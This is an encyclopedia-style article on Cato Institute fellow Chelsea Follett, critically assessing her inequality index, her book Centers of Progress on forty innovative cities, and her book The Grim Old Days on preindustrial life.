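# Chelsea Follett: Career, Books, and Writing on Technology and AI

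## Education, the Cato Institute and HumanProgress.org

Chelsea Follett is a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. She works with HumanProgress.org, a Cato website that publishes data and essays on long-term improvements in human well-being. Her two books are *Centers of Progress* (2023), on forty cities, and *The Grim Old Days* (2026), on life before the Industrial Revolution. She has discussed technology and artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in interviews on *The Human Progress Podcast*.

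Follett's Cato Institute staff profile, *Chelsea Follett*, lists a BA in government and English from the College of William & Mary and an MA in foreign affairs from the University of Virginia, where she concentrated on international relations and political theory. The University of Virginia's *Meet the 5 Alumni on Forbes’ New ‘30 Under 30’ Lists* gives 2014 as the year she finished the master's degree. Her first foreign affairs course there included *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, psychologist Steven Pinker's book on the historical decline of violence. Follett told the student newspaper that it was her favorite reading in the class and her first contact with some of the ideas behind HumanProgress.org (Nicholson, Schweikert and colleagues, 2017, *Forbes ‘30 under 30’ recognizes five U.Va alumni*). She also credited an internship at the Rutherford Institute, a civil liberties group in Charlottesville,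 with giving her several perspectives that she still used at work.

By November 2017, Follett was managing editor of HumanProgress.org. That month, Forbes named her to its 2018 30 Under 30 list in the Law and Policy category. She was also a policy analyst at Cato's Center for Global Liberty and Prosperity, the department that houses the website. She still held both titles on February 3, 2026, when Cato published one of her studies, but by August 2026 Cato listed her as a research fellow.

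Follett is managing editor of HumanProgress.org, a role that normally involves running a publication's daily production under its editor, in this case the site's founder, Marian Tupy. In 2017, the University of Virginia described her job as working with a team that used data, on subjects from internet use to crime rates, to correct gloomy misperceptions in the media. While managing editor, she has also written policy studies, newspaper opinion pieces and a book.

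### Cato and its website

Ed Crane, Charles Koch and Murray Rothbard founded Cato in 1977 to promote individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peace. Koch, the head of the conglomerate Koch Industries, later fell out with Crane, Cato's president. According to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups, Crane accused Koch of trying to make the institute serve a partisan agenda. In June 2012 Charles Koch and his brother David agreed to end a lawsuit over Cato's shares in exchange for Crane's retirement.

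Cato takes no government money. Individuals supplied 79 percent of its funding in fiscal year 2023, foundations 4 percent and corporations 2 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *Funding Sources*. Its tax filing for the year to March 2025, reproduced by ProPublica, shows revenue of $62.8 million, 91.3 percent of it from contributions. DonorsTrust, a fund through which conservative and libertarian donors make grants, gave Cato $1,288,125 in 2024, AllSides reported.

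Tupy started HumanProgress.org in 2013. Varagur (2015), in *The Human Race Is Doing Pretty Well. Just Look At The Data*, described his premise that the media misuse data and so paint too dark a picture of development. The Cato Institute announced the site with tools for comparing countries and drawing charts, and more than 500 data sets, all from outside bodies such as the World Bank, the United Nations and the OECD. In that announcement, Tupy argued for comparing the present with "a much more imperfect past" rather than an imagined utopia. *Who We Are* states that the site still produces no data of its own and lists the John Templeton Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust as its main supporters. The advisory board includes Pinker and the Nobel laureate economists Angus Deaton and Joel Mokyr, according to *Our Team*.

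When Cato launched the site, it promised to let the evidence speak for itself. It was franker about the site's purpose when it asked the John Templeton Foundation for $217,000 to improve it. The request said the project existed to teach the public about the link between progress and economic freedom, and it called explaining capitalism as the source of modern abundance "crucial." The site's claims that life has improved and that free markets deserve the credit each need their own evidence.

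### The 2023 inequality index

Both claims appear in the Inequality of Human Progress Index, which *Global Inequality in Well-Being Has Decreased across Many Dimensions* (Follett and Geloso, 2023) introduced on June 8, 2023. Follett and Vincent Geloso, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to measure gaps between countries in more than income. They explained why with an example from the economist P. T. Bauer, who noted that a household's income per head rises when a child dies.

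They built the index in two stages. First they scored 142 countries on eight measures for every year from 1990 to 2018, with a fixed minimum and maximum for each measure, and combined the scores into a Human Progress Index. Then they calculated how unequal the countries' results were, mainly with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when inequality is total. They also calculated Gini coefficients for each measure separately, using unprocessed figures and every country with enough data.

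| Dimension | Measure | Range used for scoring | Change in the measure's own Gini since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | Life expectancy at birth | 20 to 87 years | −29.2% |
| Childhood survival | Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 0.01 to 300 | Rose |
| Nutrition | Calories per person per day | 1,500 to 3,850 | −30.0% |
| Safe environment | Outdoor air pollution deaths per 100,000 | 0.01 to 250 | Rose |
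| Opportunity | Mean years of schooling | 0.01 to 16 | −29.0% |
| Information | Internet users | Near 0 to 100% | −70.4% |
| Material well-being | GDP per person | $100 to $75,000 | Rose, then fell from the mid-2000s |
| Political freedom | Democracy score | 0 to 40 | −41.1% |

The simplest way to score a country would be to ask how far it has come from the minimum to the maximum, and Follett and Geloso do this for GDP. For the other seven measures they use a logarithmic formula, where $x$ is the country's figure, $m$ the maximum and $m_0$ the minimum:

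$$I = \frac{\ln(m - m_0) - \ln(m - x)}{\ln(m - m_0)}$$

Life expectancy, for example, has limits of 20 and 87 years. A country at 50 years scores 0.14, one at 60 scores 0.22, one at 70 scores 0.33 and one at 80 scores 0.54. Ten extra years add about 0.075 for a country starting at 50 and 0.21 for one starting at 70, while on a straight scale they would add 0.15 from any starting point. The reasoning is that gains get harder to make as a country nears the upper limit, so late gains should count for more.

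Now imagine a world of two countries. In the poorer one life expectancy rises from 50 to 65, and in the richer one from 75 to 82. Their scores go from 0.14 and 0.41 to 0.26 and 0.62. The Gini for the pair drops from 0.24 to 0.20, so on this measure the world has become more equal. (The distance between the two scores has nevertheless grown, from 0.27 to 0.35, because the Gini tracks the distance relative to the total.)

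Follett and Geloso combine the eight scores by multiplying them and taking the eighth root. The UN similarly combines the three parts of its Human Development Index (health, schooling and income). Multiplication favors balanced progress. With three measures at 0.4, raising one of them to 0.6 gives a result of 0.458, while spreading the same gain over all three gives 0.467. A zero on any measure makes the result zero, on the reasoning that perfect health and a fine education are worthless to someone with no income.

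Including internet access makes the measured fall in inequality between countries much larger, because almost nobody was online in 1990. Between 1990 and 2018, inequality fell by 35.3 to 49.4 percent with internet access included and by 16.1 to 22.3 percent without it, depending on whether large countries count for more. Follett and Geloso published both versions and explained why they differ.

They were less careful in concluding that equality has grown faster than existing series suggest. Unweighted and without the internet component, the Gini coefficient of their index fell 16.1 percent, while that of the UN index fell 23.7 percent. They acknowledge this comparison in the text. Against the UN series, the claim depends on the internet component. It is better supported against the index of the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura, which is constructed more like theirs. Measured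 by mean log deviation, another measure of inequality, inequality fell 26.7 percent in his index and 34.4 percent in theirs without the internet component.

### Ceilings and absolute gaps

Several of the eight measures have a natural ceiling. No country can have more than 100 percent of its people online or exceed the maximum democracy score. Literacy, which the index leaves out in favor of years of schooling, also has a ceiling. Once rich countries are close to the top, only the others can rise much, so the figures converge more or less automatically. The gains are real, since people in poor countries did get online. But a 70 percent fall in the Gini for internet access is roughly what one would expect of any technology that starts in a few countries and then spreads to nearly all of them, and it is little indication of whether poor countries are catching up in areas with no upper limit.

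Follett and Geloso use the logarithmic formula to address the ceiling problem. Because the formula gives extra weight to gains near the top, they argue, equal gains for every country would raise measured inequality, so a fall can only mean that poorer countries gained substantially more. This argument is good for countries already in the upper part of a scale, but it fails lower down. Suppose average schooling rises by three years in two countries, from 2 to 5 in a poor one and from 9 to 12 in a rich one. The poor country's score rises from 0.05 to 0.13 and the rich country's from 0.30 to 0.50, and the Gini for the pair falls from 0.36 to 0.29. So part of the measured decline could come from equal gains, at least for schooling, where many countries began near the bottom. The formula also doesn't correct for the ceiling in the table's single-measure Ginis, which use raw figures.

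The other difficulty is that relative gaps, such as those in income, can shrink while absolute gaps grow. If income per person rises from $1,000 to $3,000 in a poor country and from $40,000 to $60,000 in a rich one, the ratio between them halves, from 40 to 20, but the difference grows from $39,000 to $57,000. A Gini coefficient reflects only the first change. Follett and Geloso do not address this directly. They write that "absolute rather than relative measures of progress remain the best standard" for judging institutions and policies, but they are referring to how well people live, not to the size of the gap between countries. They add that income gaps mean less in rich societies, where some people choose leisure or enjoyable work over higher pay. That is a fair point about people within a wealthy country, but it has little bearing on the gap between a wealthy country and a poor one.

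The same problem occurs in reverse with infant mortality. Suppose deaths per 1,000 births fall from 100 to 50 in a poor country and from 10 to 4 in a rich one. The gap narrows from 90 deaths to 46, but the Gini of deaths rises because the rich country made the larger proportional cut. Counting surviving infants instead would make the Gini fall. Follett and Geloso used deaths for the single-measure figure and reported the unwelcome result, explaining that rich countries have the newest neonatal care. They suggest that inequality in air pollution rose because pollution tends to increase in the early stages of growth and fall later, and some countries are still in the early stages. Neither increase in inequality shows that conditions for infants or air quality got worse in poor countries.

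The index also uses national averages, because Follett and Geloso lacked detailed figures on distribution within many countries. A widening gap between rich and poor within one country would therefore not show up in it. Outside research supports the index's broad direction, at least on income. The economist Branko Milanovic found that global income inequality had fallen a great deal even though the gap between rich and poor had widened in the West, as Shin (2023) reported in *The world’s top inequality researcher breaks down his surprising findings*.

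Follett and Geloso (2026) extended the index to 2021 in *COVID-19 Slowed but Couldn’t Stop the Fall in Global Inequality*. They had to replace their schooling and democracy sources, so the new figures are not exactly comparable with the old ones. The long decline in inequality remained, but it stalled during the pandemic. The unweighted Gini, excluding internet access, was 0.221 in 2019 and 0.223 in 2021, according to the full text from the Cato Institute. Gaps in life expectancy grew in 2020 and 2021, the gap in air pollution deaths reached a record, and the gap in internet access kept shrinking.

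Follett and Geloso concluded from the stall that undisturbed markets are essential to progress. The index cannot establish that, because none of its eight components measures trade, regulation or economic freedom, and because the stall coincided with a deadly disease, lockdowns, closed schools and disrupted health care. For their claim about markets, they rely on other research that links economic freedom to wealth and wealth to resilience in the pandemic.

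They also used the update to argue against global wealth taxes and larger foreign aid programs. They noted hopes that AI will speed up development and fears that it will widen the gap between countries, and criticized aid proposals prompted by those fears, including a UN plan for a "global AI fund." They objected that aid in general has repeatedly failed to produce development, an argument that involves no forecast about AI. In *A reality check on the inequality panic*, a newspaper piece on the same findings, Follett wrote that many of the proposed remedies could undermine the progress that the index records.

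## Centers of Progress, the 2023 book on forty cities

*Centers of Progress* began as Follett's list of things that people in modern societies take for granted, such as sanitation, writing and a stable food supply. She looked for where each had originated. She told Paul Meany, an editor at Cato's website Libertarianism.org, that she had not planned to write about cities but traced most of the items to a particular city. She published the results as a biweekly column on HumanProgress.org, which reached its fifteenth installment in November 2020. She called each city a center of progress, meaning a place that contributed an unusual amount to human advancement in a particular period. Follett told McGillis (2023), the economics editor of City Journal, that readers sent in suggestions and she expanded the essays into a book.

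Cato published *Centers of Progress* in 2023 with a foreword by the British science writer Matt Ridley. On August 25, HumanProgress.org announced the book as upcoming, and on September 19 it ran Follett's introduction. Some booksellers give a later publication date, including the Australian chain Angus & Robertson, which lists January 1, 2024, months after the first reviews.

Each of the forty chapters runs to about eight pages and ties one city to one advance, such as Seville to navigation or New York to finance. The labels are loose; Follett told Meany that Vienna did not invent music, nor Agra architecture, but that many people see them as high points of those arts. In a review for the Independent Institute, the political scientist Michael Munger found some of the labels "amusingly narrow" and took them as tongue in cheek.

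### Jericho, Dubrovnik and San Francisco

The book opens with Jericho, chosen for its role in early agriculture. Around 9000 BC, people archaeologists call Natufians began camping at an oasis in the Jordan Valley for longer each year, until they stayed for good. They sowed the seeds of plants they already ate. Over many generations, a wild grass became a wheat that kept its seeds on the stalk, which made harvesting far easier. Follett notes that researchers disagree about how deliberate this was and where in the region farming began. By about 8000 BC, Jericho had perhaps 2,000 inhabitants and a stone wall more than 11 feet high, which protected the stored grain from raiders.

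Dubrovnik, now in Croatia but then the independent Republic of Ragusa, represents public health. According to *Where Innovation Happens*, a review in The Bulwark by the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, the city restricted the dumping of waste in 1272, banned pigs from the streets in 1336 and opened a permanent public health office in 1390. It also made travelers from plague-stricken places wait before entering. Follett told McGillis that this quarantine allowed Dubrovnik to keep its port open and expand its trade during the Black Death, while Venice at times had to shut itself off completely. She connects the achievement with the city's love of liberty, the single word on its flag. But the measures were government rules, and quarantine restricts movement, so the chapter makes a better case for competent government in a trading city than for freedom alone.

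The last chapter is about San Francisco and the digital revolution, though many of the events in Follett's account happened elsewhere. William Hewlett and David Packard founded their company in Palo Alto in 1939 to make oscilloscopes, and switched to radar and artillery technology during the Second World War. The first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came from the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. It weighed 30 tons, cost about $500,000 and calculated firing tables for artillery, among other things. William Shockley and two colleagues had already won fame for the transistor, a product of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, when Shockley moved west in 1956, partly to be near his ailing mother. There he set up the first company in the future Silicon Valley to work on silicon transistors. (Follett calls it the first anywhere, but Texas Instruments was already selling them in 1954.)

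Shockley was hard to work for, and in 1957 eight of his employees left to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Atari, Apple and Oracle followed in the 1970s, then eBay, Yahoo, PayPal and Google in the 1990s. In his review, Zubrin credits the Bay Area with both the transistor and the first digital computer. Follett credits it with neither in the online version of the chapter, but says it turned such inventions into companies and cheap products.

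Follett writes about computing mostly from the user's side, covering grocery deliveries, ride-hailing, vacation rentals, group chats at work, and flexible hours for people who earn money through apps. She gives one sentence to worries about privacy, cyberbullying, social media addiction and the moderation of online speech, then writes that most people would agree the gains are larger. That may well be true, but she offers no evidence. In the online version, she also writes that ENIAC was about 13 times less powerful than a smartphone. ENIAC could do roughly 5,000 additions a second and a phone can do billions, so her figure greatly understates the progress since then.

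### Three conditions

According to Cato's summary of Follett's *Centers of Progress*, most of the cities reached their creative peak in times of relative peace, had large populations, and were socially, intellectually and economically free for their era and open to trade and foreign ideas.

Follett explains how she thinks each condition contributes to progress. More people means more conversations, more trade and more attempts to solve a problem, so someone is more likely to find a good idea. Peace lets inventors pool what they know, and freedom lets them act on it. She told Thomas Walker-Werth that freedom was the most powerful of the three, in an interview also titled *Centers of Progress* and published in The Objective Standard in December 2023. She said economic freedom matters even for art and science because commerce pays for them, citing the patrons who funded the art of Renaissance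 Florence and the heir to a soap business who funded Isaac Newton's *Principia*.

Follett claims that these conditions produce progress, so a city that protects them will get more of it. She has stated this claim in a strong and a weak form. She told Walker-Werth that progress is impossible without the freedom to discuss and experiment. She told Meany that the right conditions "drastically increase the chances" of success, but that luck also plays a part, and that a city can have all of them and still fail, or none of them and succeed. That last concession contradicts the strong form, so the weak form is the one worth testing.

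### The cities that are not in the book

A book about forty successful cities can't test whether being peaceful, free and crowded helps a city become a center of progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that history offers 1,000 cities, including the forty, and that 32 of the forty had all three conditions. If 800 of the 1,000 had the conditions, then 4 percent of the cities with them became centers of progress (32 of 800), and so did 4 percent of the cities without them (8 of 200). The conditions would make no difference. If only 200 cities had the conditions, the success rates would be 16 percent with them and 1 percent without. The forty chapters would be the same in either case. Telling the two cases apart would require a sample of cities chosen without regard to how they turned out, including some that had all three conditions but invented nothing of note.

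Follett told McGillis that she mostly "reverse-engineered" the cities from the achievements. This is a good way to organize a popular history, and if she had chosen every city that way, the missing failures would be the main problem. But she told Meany that Hong Kong was neither the origin of an innovation nor the pinnacle of an art, and that she included it because it showed how quickly an economy can grow under the right policies. Hong Kong may be an excellent example of what economic freedom can do, but it can't count as independent evidence that centers of progress tend to be free, since its policies are the reason it is on the list.

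The population condition has a similar flaw. Jericho had only a few thousand people, so Follett counted as a city any gathering that was unusually large for its time, which makes every entry populous by definition. Some of the crowding and cosmopolitan mix is also a result of success, since, as she acknowledges, thriving cities attract migrants, who help them thrive further.

"Relatively free" is similarly vague. The book credits Memphis with early scientific medicine through Imhotep, who served a pharaoh, and Ur with the oldest surviving legal code, issued by a king. Both cities may have been free by Bronze Age standards, but it is hard to say what would have counted as unfree.

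Comparisons of the same city at different times are better evidence, because geography and much else stay constant. Baghdad is Follett's main example. Under the Abbasid caliphs it drew scholars of many faiths and made advances in astronomy and mathematics. Then a less tolerant faction gained power, and later the Mongols sacked the city. The sequence fits her account, although it is difficult to say how much damage intolerance did and how much the invasion did. Hong Kong is another example. It grew rapidly under free-market policies, and Follett describes its freedoms as crumbling under the Chinese Communist Party.

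The Athenian case in AdamSmithWorks' *Extra* (2023), a commentary by Janet Bufton on another Follett interview, is closer to the kind of failure the book needs. Follett said that people in ancient Athens discovered steam power but used it only as a novelty, though historians usually connect the best-known ancient steam device with Hero of Alexandria. Bufton adds a Roman example from the urban theorist Jane Jacobs. Rome had superb aqueducts, but slaves carried the water into most homes and weren't free to develop plumbing that would have spared them the work. This example supports Follett on freedom, but it also shows that a city can be inventive in some areas while denying many of its people freedom, so a single verdict on whether the city was free is less useful.

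### War and rivalry

Follett points out that Mainz, the subject of the chapter on printing, is an exception. Johannes Gutenberg grew up there amid feuds between the nobility and the guilds. In 1411, 117 nobles fled the city after rioters burned some of their houses, and hunger riots followed in 1413. Gutenberg probably developed his press in Strasbourg, returned to Mainz in 1448 and had a press running by 1450. In 1461 two rival archbishops went to war over the city. One of them sacked it, and the printers Gutenberg had trained scattered across Europe, taking the craft with them. Follett concludes that instability sped up the spread of printing.

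This exception may be smaller than she thinks. The University of Oxford's *Beyond Mainz* finds the diaspora story plausible for the first presses in Rome and Cologne, but notes that printing in Bamberg and Strasbourg began well before the war. Early Dutch printing, perhaps from Utrecht, has no clear link to Mainz. So the craft was already spreading, and the war only partly explains why it spread further. The invention itself, though, still came out of decades of upheaval.

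Houston is harder to reconcile with the theory. The city was at peace in the 1960s only in the narrow sense that there was no fighting in Texas. In *Centers of Progress, Pt. 39*, the online version of the chapter, Follett describes a government program that existed because of the Cold War. The United States created NASA in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and NASA chose Houston for its control center because of the climate, the port, the nearby university and perhaps the influence of Vice President Lyndon Johnson, a Texan. Follett calls international rivalry a major motive and writes that crewed exploration stagnated once the Cold War ended. But the last Moon landing was in 1972, soon after the Americans had won the race and almost two decades before the Soviet collapse. Whichever date marks the slowdown, the progress came from competition between hostile states and slowed when that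 competition eased.

Follett disputes the general argument that war drives invention, whose defenders usually cite the computer. She told both Meany and Walker-Werth that wartime secrecy kept computing's pioneers apart. Konrad Zuse in Berlin could not compare notes with the Americans, and even the Americans could not freely share their work with one another. She suggested that computers might have come sooner without the war, but admitted that this can't be tested. Her point about secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves out money. ENIAC was a military project, Hewlett-Packard made equipment for the war, and Fairchild's chips went into the Apollo spacecraft. Peace would have allowed more collaboration, but there might have been no money for a 30-ton machine that needed constant repairs.

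### Reviews, and cities after COVID

The reviews were friendly, and most came from conservative or free-market outlets. Zubrin praised the book in The Bulwark but disputed several choices. He wrote that the Pacific settlement of Nan Madol and the Maya city of Chichén Itzá made real advances, in seafaring and team sports respectively, but that the rest of the world did not learn these from them. He would have picked Gdańsk over Berlin for the defeat of communism. National Review similarly observed, though not as a criticism, that the English judges who shaped the common law had never heard of Ur. Some of the forty cities, then, were early examples of an advance rather than its source, and the subtitle's claim that they changed the world is too strong for them. National Review also described hardship and strife as frequent sparks for innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the book's emphasis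 on peace.

Samuel Gregg of the American Institute for Economic Research questioned the idea of progress itself. In Religion & Liberty Online's *Cities*, he recalled that educated opinion in the 1920s regarded eugenics as advanced science. Follett, as quoted by Bufton, defines progress as whatever "empirically seems to be bettering human wellbeing," such as longer lives, rising literacy and votes for women. This definition handles Gregg's example fairly well because it depends on results, not on what educated people admire. It is less useful for judging music in Vienna or architecture in Agra. Gregg still called the book's case for progress measured. He counted 22 of the forty cities as Western.

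In the Pacific Research Institute's *BOOK REVIEW*, the writer Jeremy Lott asks whether cities are still the engines of civilization after COVID. He cites figures showing that 28 of the 50 largest American cities lost residents between April 2020 and 2022, with San Francisco down 7.5 percent, while Fort Worth grew by 4.2 percent. These figures measure where people chose to live rather than where they invent things, and Fort Worth's growth was also city growth. Lott also doubts that planners can use the book as a recipe. He writes that its conditions are probably necessary but not sufficient, and that trying to build the next Silicon Valley is an expensive folly.

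Follett's advice is more modest than that. She told Walker-Werth that golden ages tend to be short and that cities which are doing well should protect peace, free speech and economic freedom. On remote work, she allows in the book that cities may matter less in future. She told McGillis that virtual reality might one day make a meeting between distant colleagues feel like sharing a room, but that "we're not quite there yet." (She returned to the subject in July 2026 with a post titled *Evolving Markets Drove the Remote Work Revolution*.)

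Follett wrote in the book that San Francisco's golden age had ended, that many technology companies had left and that breakthroughs were happening elsewhere. This was already doubtful when the book came out, because OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released ChatGPT the previous November. *San Francisco Is Making an AI-Powered Comeback* (Weber, 2026) describes the city as slowly emerging from its pandemic decline by the fall of 2024. The recovery weakens Follett's claim about San Francisco but supports her larger point about cities, because many AI developers still chose to crowd into one of the most expensive cities in the country when they could work from almost anywhere.

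## The Grim Old Days, the 2026 book on preindustrial life

Follett's second book began as a series of posts about books by other writers. She published the first on HumanProgress.org on March 2, 2023. It covered *A World Lit Only by Fire*, William Manchester's bestseller on medieval and Renaissance Europe, and quoted at length from its passages on filth, hunger and public burnings. A post on colonial America followed eight days later, and then the series stopped for sixteen months. Between July 2024 and August 2025, Follett added 19 more *Grim Old Days* posts. Nearly every one discussed a single work of history, and their subjects included dentistry, drinking water, infanticide and artificial light.

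The first post opens with an imaginary village where people dance around maypoles until smokestacks spoil village life. The same scene appears in an essay Follett wrote for a special issue of the online magazine Big Think in November 2025, and in the publisher's description of *The Grim Old Days: An Introduction to the Preindustrial Past*. Cato set October 20, 2026, as the book's release date. The 536-page book covers everyday life by topic, from birth to death, and focuses mainly on the peasantry. On October 30 Follett promoted it on Cato's blog as a true scary story for Halloween.

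Follett argues that life before industry was far worse than nostalgic accounts suggest, and that industrialization made ordinary people better off. Cato scheduled a forum on the book for November 5 and centered it on the second claim, promising to dispel the idea that the Industrial Revolution had failed to raise ordinary people's living standards.

### The case against nostalgia

Follett sees nostalgia for the preindustrial world on both the left and the right. In the Big Think essay, she writes that environmentalists idealize a lost harmony with nature, while social traditionalists idealize the families of the past. Her evidence that this nostalgia is spreading is fairly thin. It consists of remarks by a few journalists and commentators and an informal survey of students by Geloso, her co-author on the inequality index.

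She explained the mood in a May 2026 interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, a former quantitative investor, on the podcast Infinite Loops. She said that people have always believed earlier times were better, and that a line in the Old Testament warns against it. People also forget problems once they are solved, since someone who has never met a polio patient has little reason to think about polio. But a constant of human nature can't explain a recent rise, so she also partly blamed anxiety about digital technology and AI.

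The essay is a reply to a 2021 History.com article that listed seven bad effects of the Industrial Revolution, including poor nutrition, child labor and environmental harm. Follett argues much the same thing about each, that the problem existed before industrialization. Poor families already sent children to work at four or five. Rural laborers in 18th-century England might crowd into a single room of little more than 100 square feet, according to the historian Kirstin Olsen. In a post on Robert Muchembled's history of smells, Follett extends the argument to air pollution, writing that European towns and villages stank long before they had factories.

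This is a good answer to anyone who thinks child labor began with factories, but it doesn't settle whether a child in a cotton mill in 1820 was worse off than a child on a farm in 1720, which is what many critics of early industry claim. The environmental reply has a further weakness, which is that medieval people cut down much forest (Follett gives a fall in England's tree cover from 15 percent in 1086 to 6 percent in 1340) but did not warm the climate by burning fossil fuels on a large scale. She acknowledges that climate change and plastic pollution differ from past problems.

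### Cloth, hunger and working days

Some of the best evidence in the series concerns clothes. In June 2025, Follett wrote about *The Fabric of Civilization*, a history of textiles by the journalist Virginia Postrel. Postrel estimates that a woman in Roman times needed about 909 hours, or 114 eight-hour days, to spin the wool for a single garment, not counting the time spent on weaving, dyeing and sewing.

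Spinning was still slow in 18th-century Britain. In *The World Changing Technology of Textiles*, Postrel calculates that the best hand spinners would have needed around 100 hours to spin the roughly six miles of cotton yarn in a pair of jeans. One weaver used the yarn of about 20 spinners. Wool spinning employed as many as 1.5 million people in a workforce of about 4 million, and it paid miserably. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, a study of the women and children who did the work, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider tested the theory that high British wages gave inventors a reason to build machines. They too found that spinners' wages were low.

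The figures show how much labor went into things that people now buy without much thought. They also complicate Follett's suggestion in the Big Think essay that women gained independence during the Industrial Revolution because more of them entered the labor force. If hundreds of thousands of women were already spinning for pay, it is not obvious that participation rose, and the new machines put many of them out of work.

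Follett cites Manchester's claim that preindustrial Europe had a famine every four years on average. Manchester was a journalist and biographer, not a medievalist, and specialists received his book badly. Her other sources are stronger. The French historian Fernand Braudel quoted a 1662 report from Burgundy that famine had wiped out more than 10,000 families that year and forced a third of people, even in prosperous towns, to eat wild plants. Follett's post on Peter Laslett, who wrote *The World We Have Lost*, draws on English parish registers. In the harvest year of 1623–24, burials in Ashton rose to more than two and a half times their usual level. The Greystoke register for 1623 includes "a poor hungerstarved beggar child, Dorothy."

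Follett reports that Laslett also found relatively few famines in England by the end of the early modern period, because it was richer than much of Europe. This is an important qualification, since "preindustrial" covers everything from ancient Rome to Georgian London, and a starving village in Burgundy is a poor guide to an ordinary year in Kent. Industrialization also began in England, so a fair judgment of its effects should start with one of the better-fed parts of the preindustrial world.

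Follett's third argument is that medieval peasants had less leisure than people who envy them believe. The popular claim that peasants worked only 150 days a year comes from an early estimate by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who, Follett writes, later raised it to about 300. A modern employee with a five-day week works 260 days a year, before subtracting holidays. Clark's revision removes the main support for the claim that peasants had so much leisure, although 300 days may be high, since it leaves only 13 days off a year besides Sundays.

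The lack of machines only partly explains why peasants worked so much. *Collections* (2025), a blog series on premodern farmers, calculates that under ideal conditions a peasant household could have fed itself with a fairly small part of its available labor. Conditions were never ideal, because land was scarce and elites owned much of it. Unequal land ownership therefore caused some of the toil, and a change in ownership could have eased it without new machines, though it would not have produced antibiotics or cheap cloth.

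### Weaker comparisons, and a review

Other comparisons in the series are less careful. Follett notes that about 20 percent of the patients of Richard Napier, a 17th-century physician, suffered from insomnia, while 12 percent of Americans today report a diagnosis of chronic insomnia. But Napier's patients had gone to a doctor, while the American figure covers the general population, so the comparison can't show that people slept worse in the past.

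One comparison instead makes the past look better than it was. In the Laslett post, Follett concedes that people may once have been tougher, because London's suicide rate around 1660 was an estimated 2.5 to 5 per 100,000, compared with 7.3 in London now and 17.4 in England and Wales. The last figure appears to be the rate for men alone; the rate for both sexes was 11.4 in 2023. The 1660 estimate is probably too low, since suicide was a crime and families had strong reasons to hide it.

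She also told O'Shaughnessy that nearly everyone in the past was at least slightly drunk all the time. Her favorite example is a temperance society founded in Hesse in 1600, which limited its members to 14 glasses of wine a day. But one society's limit is weak evidence of how much a farmhand or a pregnant woman drank.

*The Grim Old Days* has a selection problem similar to that of *Centers of Progress*. The earlier book collected successes, and this one collects miseries, some of which people recorded because they were unusual. The most reliable evidence therefore covers whole populations. Follett said in the interview that half or more of all children once died before adulthood, which is close to what demographers estimate for much of history. In rich countries today, nearly all survive. That change alone would justify the first part of her thesis, even if every anecdote in the series were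 exceptional.

Zubrin (2026) reviewed the book for Quillette in *Life in The Grim Old Days*, three years after reviewing *Centers of Progress*. He called the new book "terrific" and wrote that, although he reads a lot of history, he had not grasped the full reality of the past before. His summary is even grimmer than the evidence, as when he writes that one of a woman's many births would almost certainly kill her. Historians put maternal deaths in early modern England at roughly one per 100 births, so a woman who gave birth seven times had about a 7 percent chance of dying that way, a risk that is appalling by modern standards but that most mothers survived.

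According to the review's subheading, humanity began to escape these conditions long before the steam engine. If so, earlier changes contributed to the escape, and the line between the grim old days and the modern world is less sharp than the word "preindustrial" implies.

### The first decades of industry

The second part of the thesis, that industrialization raised ordinary people's living standards, depends heavily on the period considered. UnHerd (2019) reported that British productivity rose during the Industrial Revolution, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew by only 4 percent between 1760 and 1820. Working hours increased greatly, food prices rose, and diets got worse. Life expectancy at birth was still 41.7 years in 1841.

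The economic historian Robert Allen calls the period "Engels' pause," after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. By 1900 real wages were two and a half times their 1780 level, and most of the gap with output had closed.

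Someone who started work at 20 in 1780 would have been 80 by the end of the first period. A 12 percent gain over a lifetime, perhaps in return for longer hours in a dirtier town, was not much of an improvement for that generation, and some people ended up worse off. Hand spinners are the clearest case, because cheap machine-made yarn benefited everyone who bought cloth but destroyed the spinners' trade.

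Industry may not have caused all of this. Britain fought France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, which pushed up prices. Its population also grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.5 million in 1841. In earlier centuries growth like that had tended to drive wages down, so holding them steady may have been an achievement. The University of Leeds's *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes a similar argument by some economic historians that workers in the early 19th century were poor because of the thousands of years without industry that came before.

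Many workers seem to have agreed that the Industrial Revolution improved their lives. The historian Emma Griffin, as quoted by Econlib, found this view in many autobiographies by working people who lived through it, and she notes that it fits badly with what generations of historians have written. The autobiographies are valuable because they record what the workers themselves thought, but those who could write a memoir and lived long enough to do so had probably done better than most.

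The wage evidence counts against Follett's thesis for roughly the first two generations, but it gives little reason to prefer life in 1700. The thesis holds for later generations, because wages rose and, from the late 19th century, child deaths fell steeply as cities built sewers and doctors learned how to prevent infection. Industrial wealth helped pay for both, although governments did much of the sanitation work. In the essay, Follett acknowledges that living conditions in the industrial era fell short of modern standards. She could say more about the pause in wage growth without undermining her thesis, since the gains did reach most workers after sixty years.

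### Progress as the exception

Near the end of the Infinite Loops interview, *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule*, Follett drew what she called a dark and pessimistic lesson from history. Most societies have stagnated or gone backward, so nobody can know that future generations will be richer, freer or more technologically advanced. "It all depends on our choices today," she said. This was also her reply to critics who think celebrating progress makes people complacent. She thinks evidence of past improvement shows that problems can be solved and gives people a reason to try.

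The claim about stagnation is well supported. According to an estimate in *Slouching Towards Utopia*, a review of the economic historian Brad DeLong's book of the same name, the average living standard rose by barely a third between the birth of Jesus and the start of the 18th century. That is about 1.5 percent per century, and real wages in late Victorian Britain grew almost that much every year.

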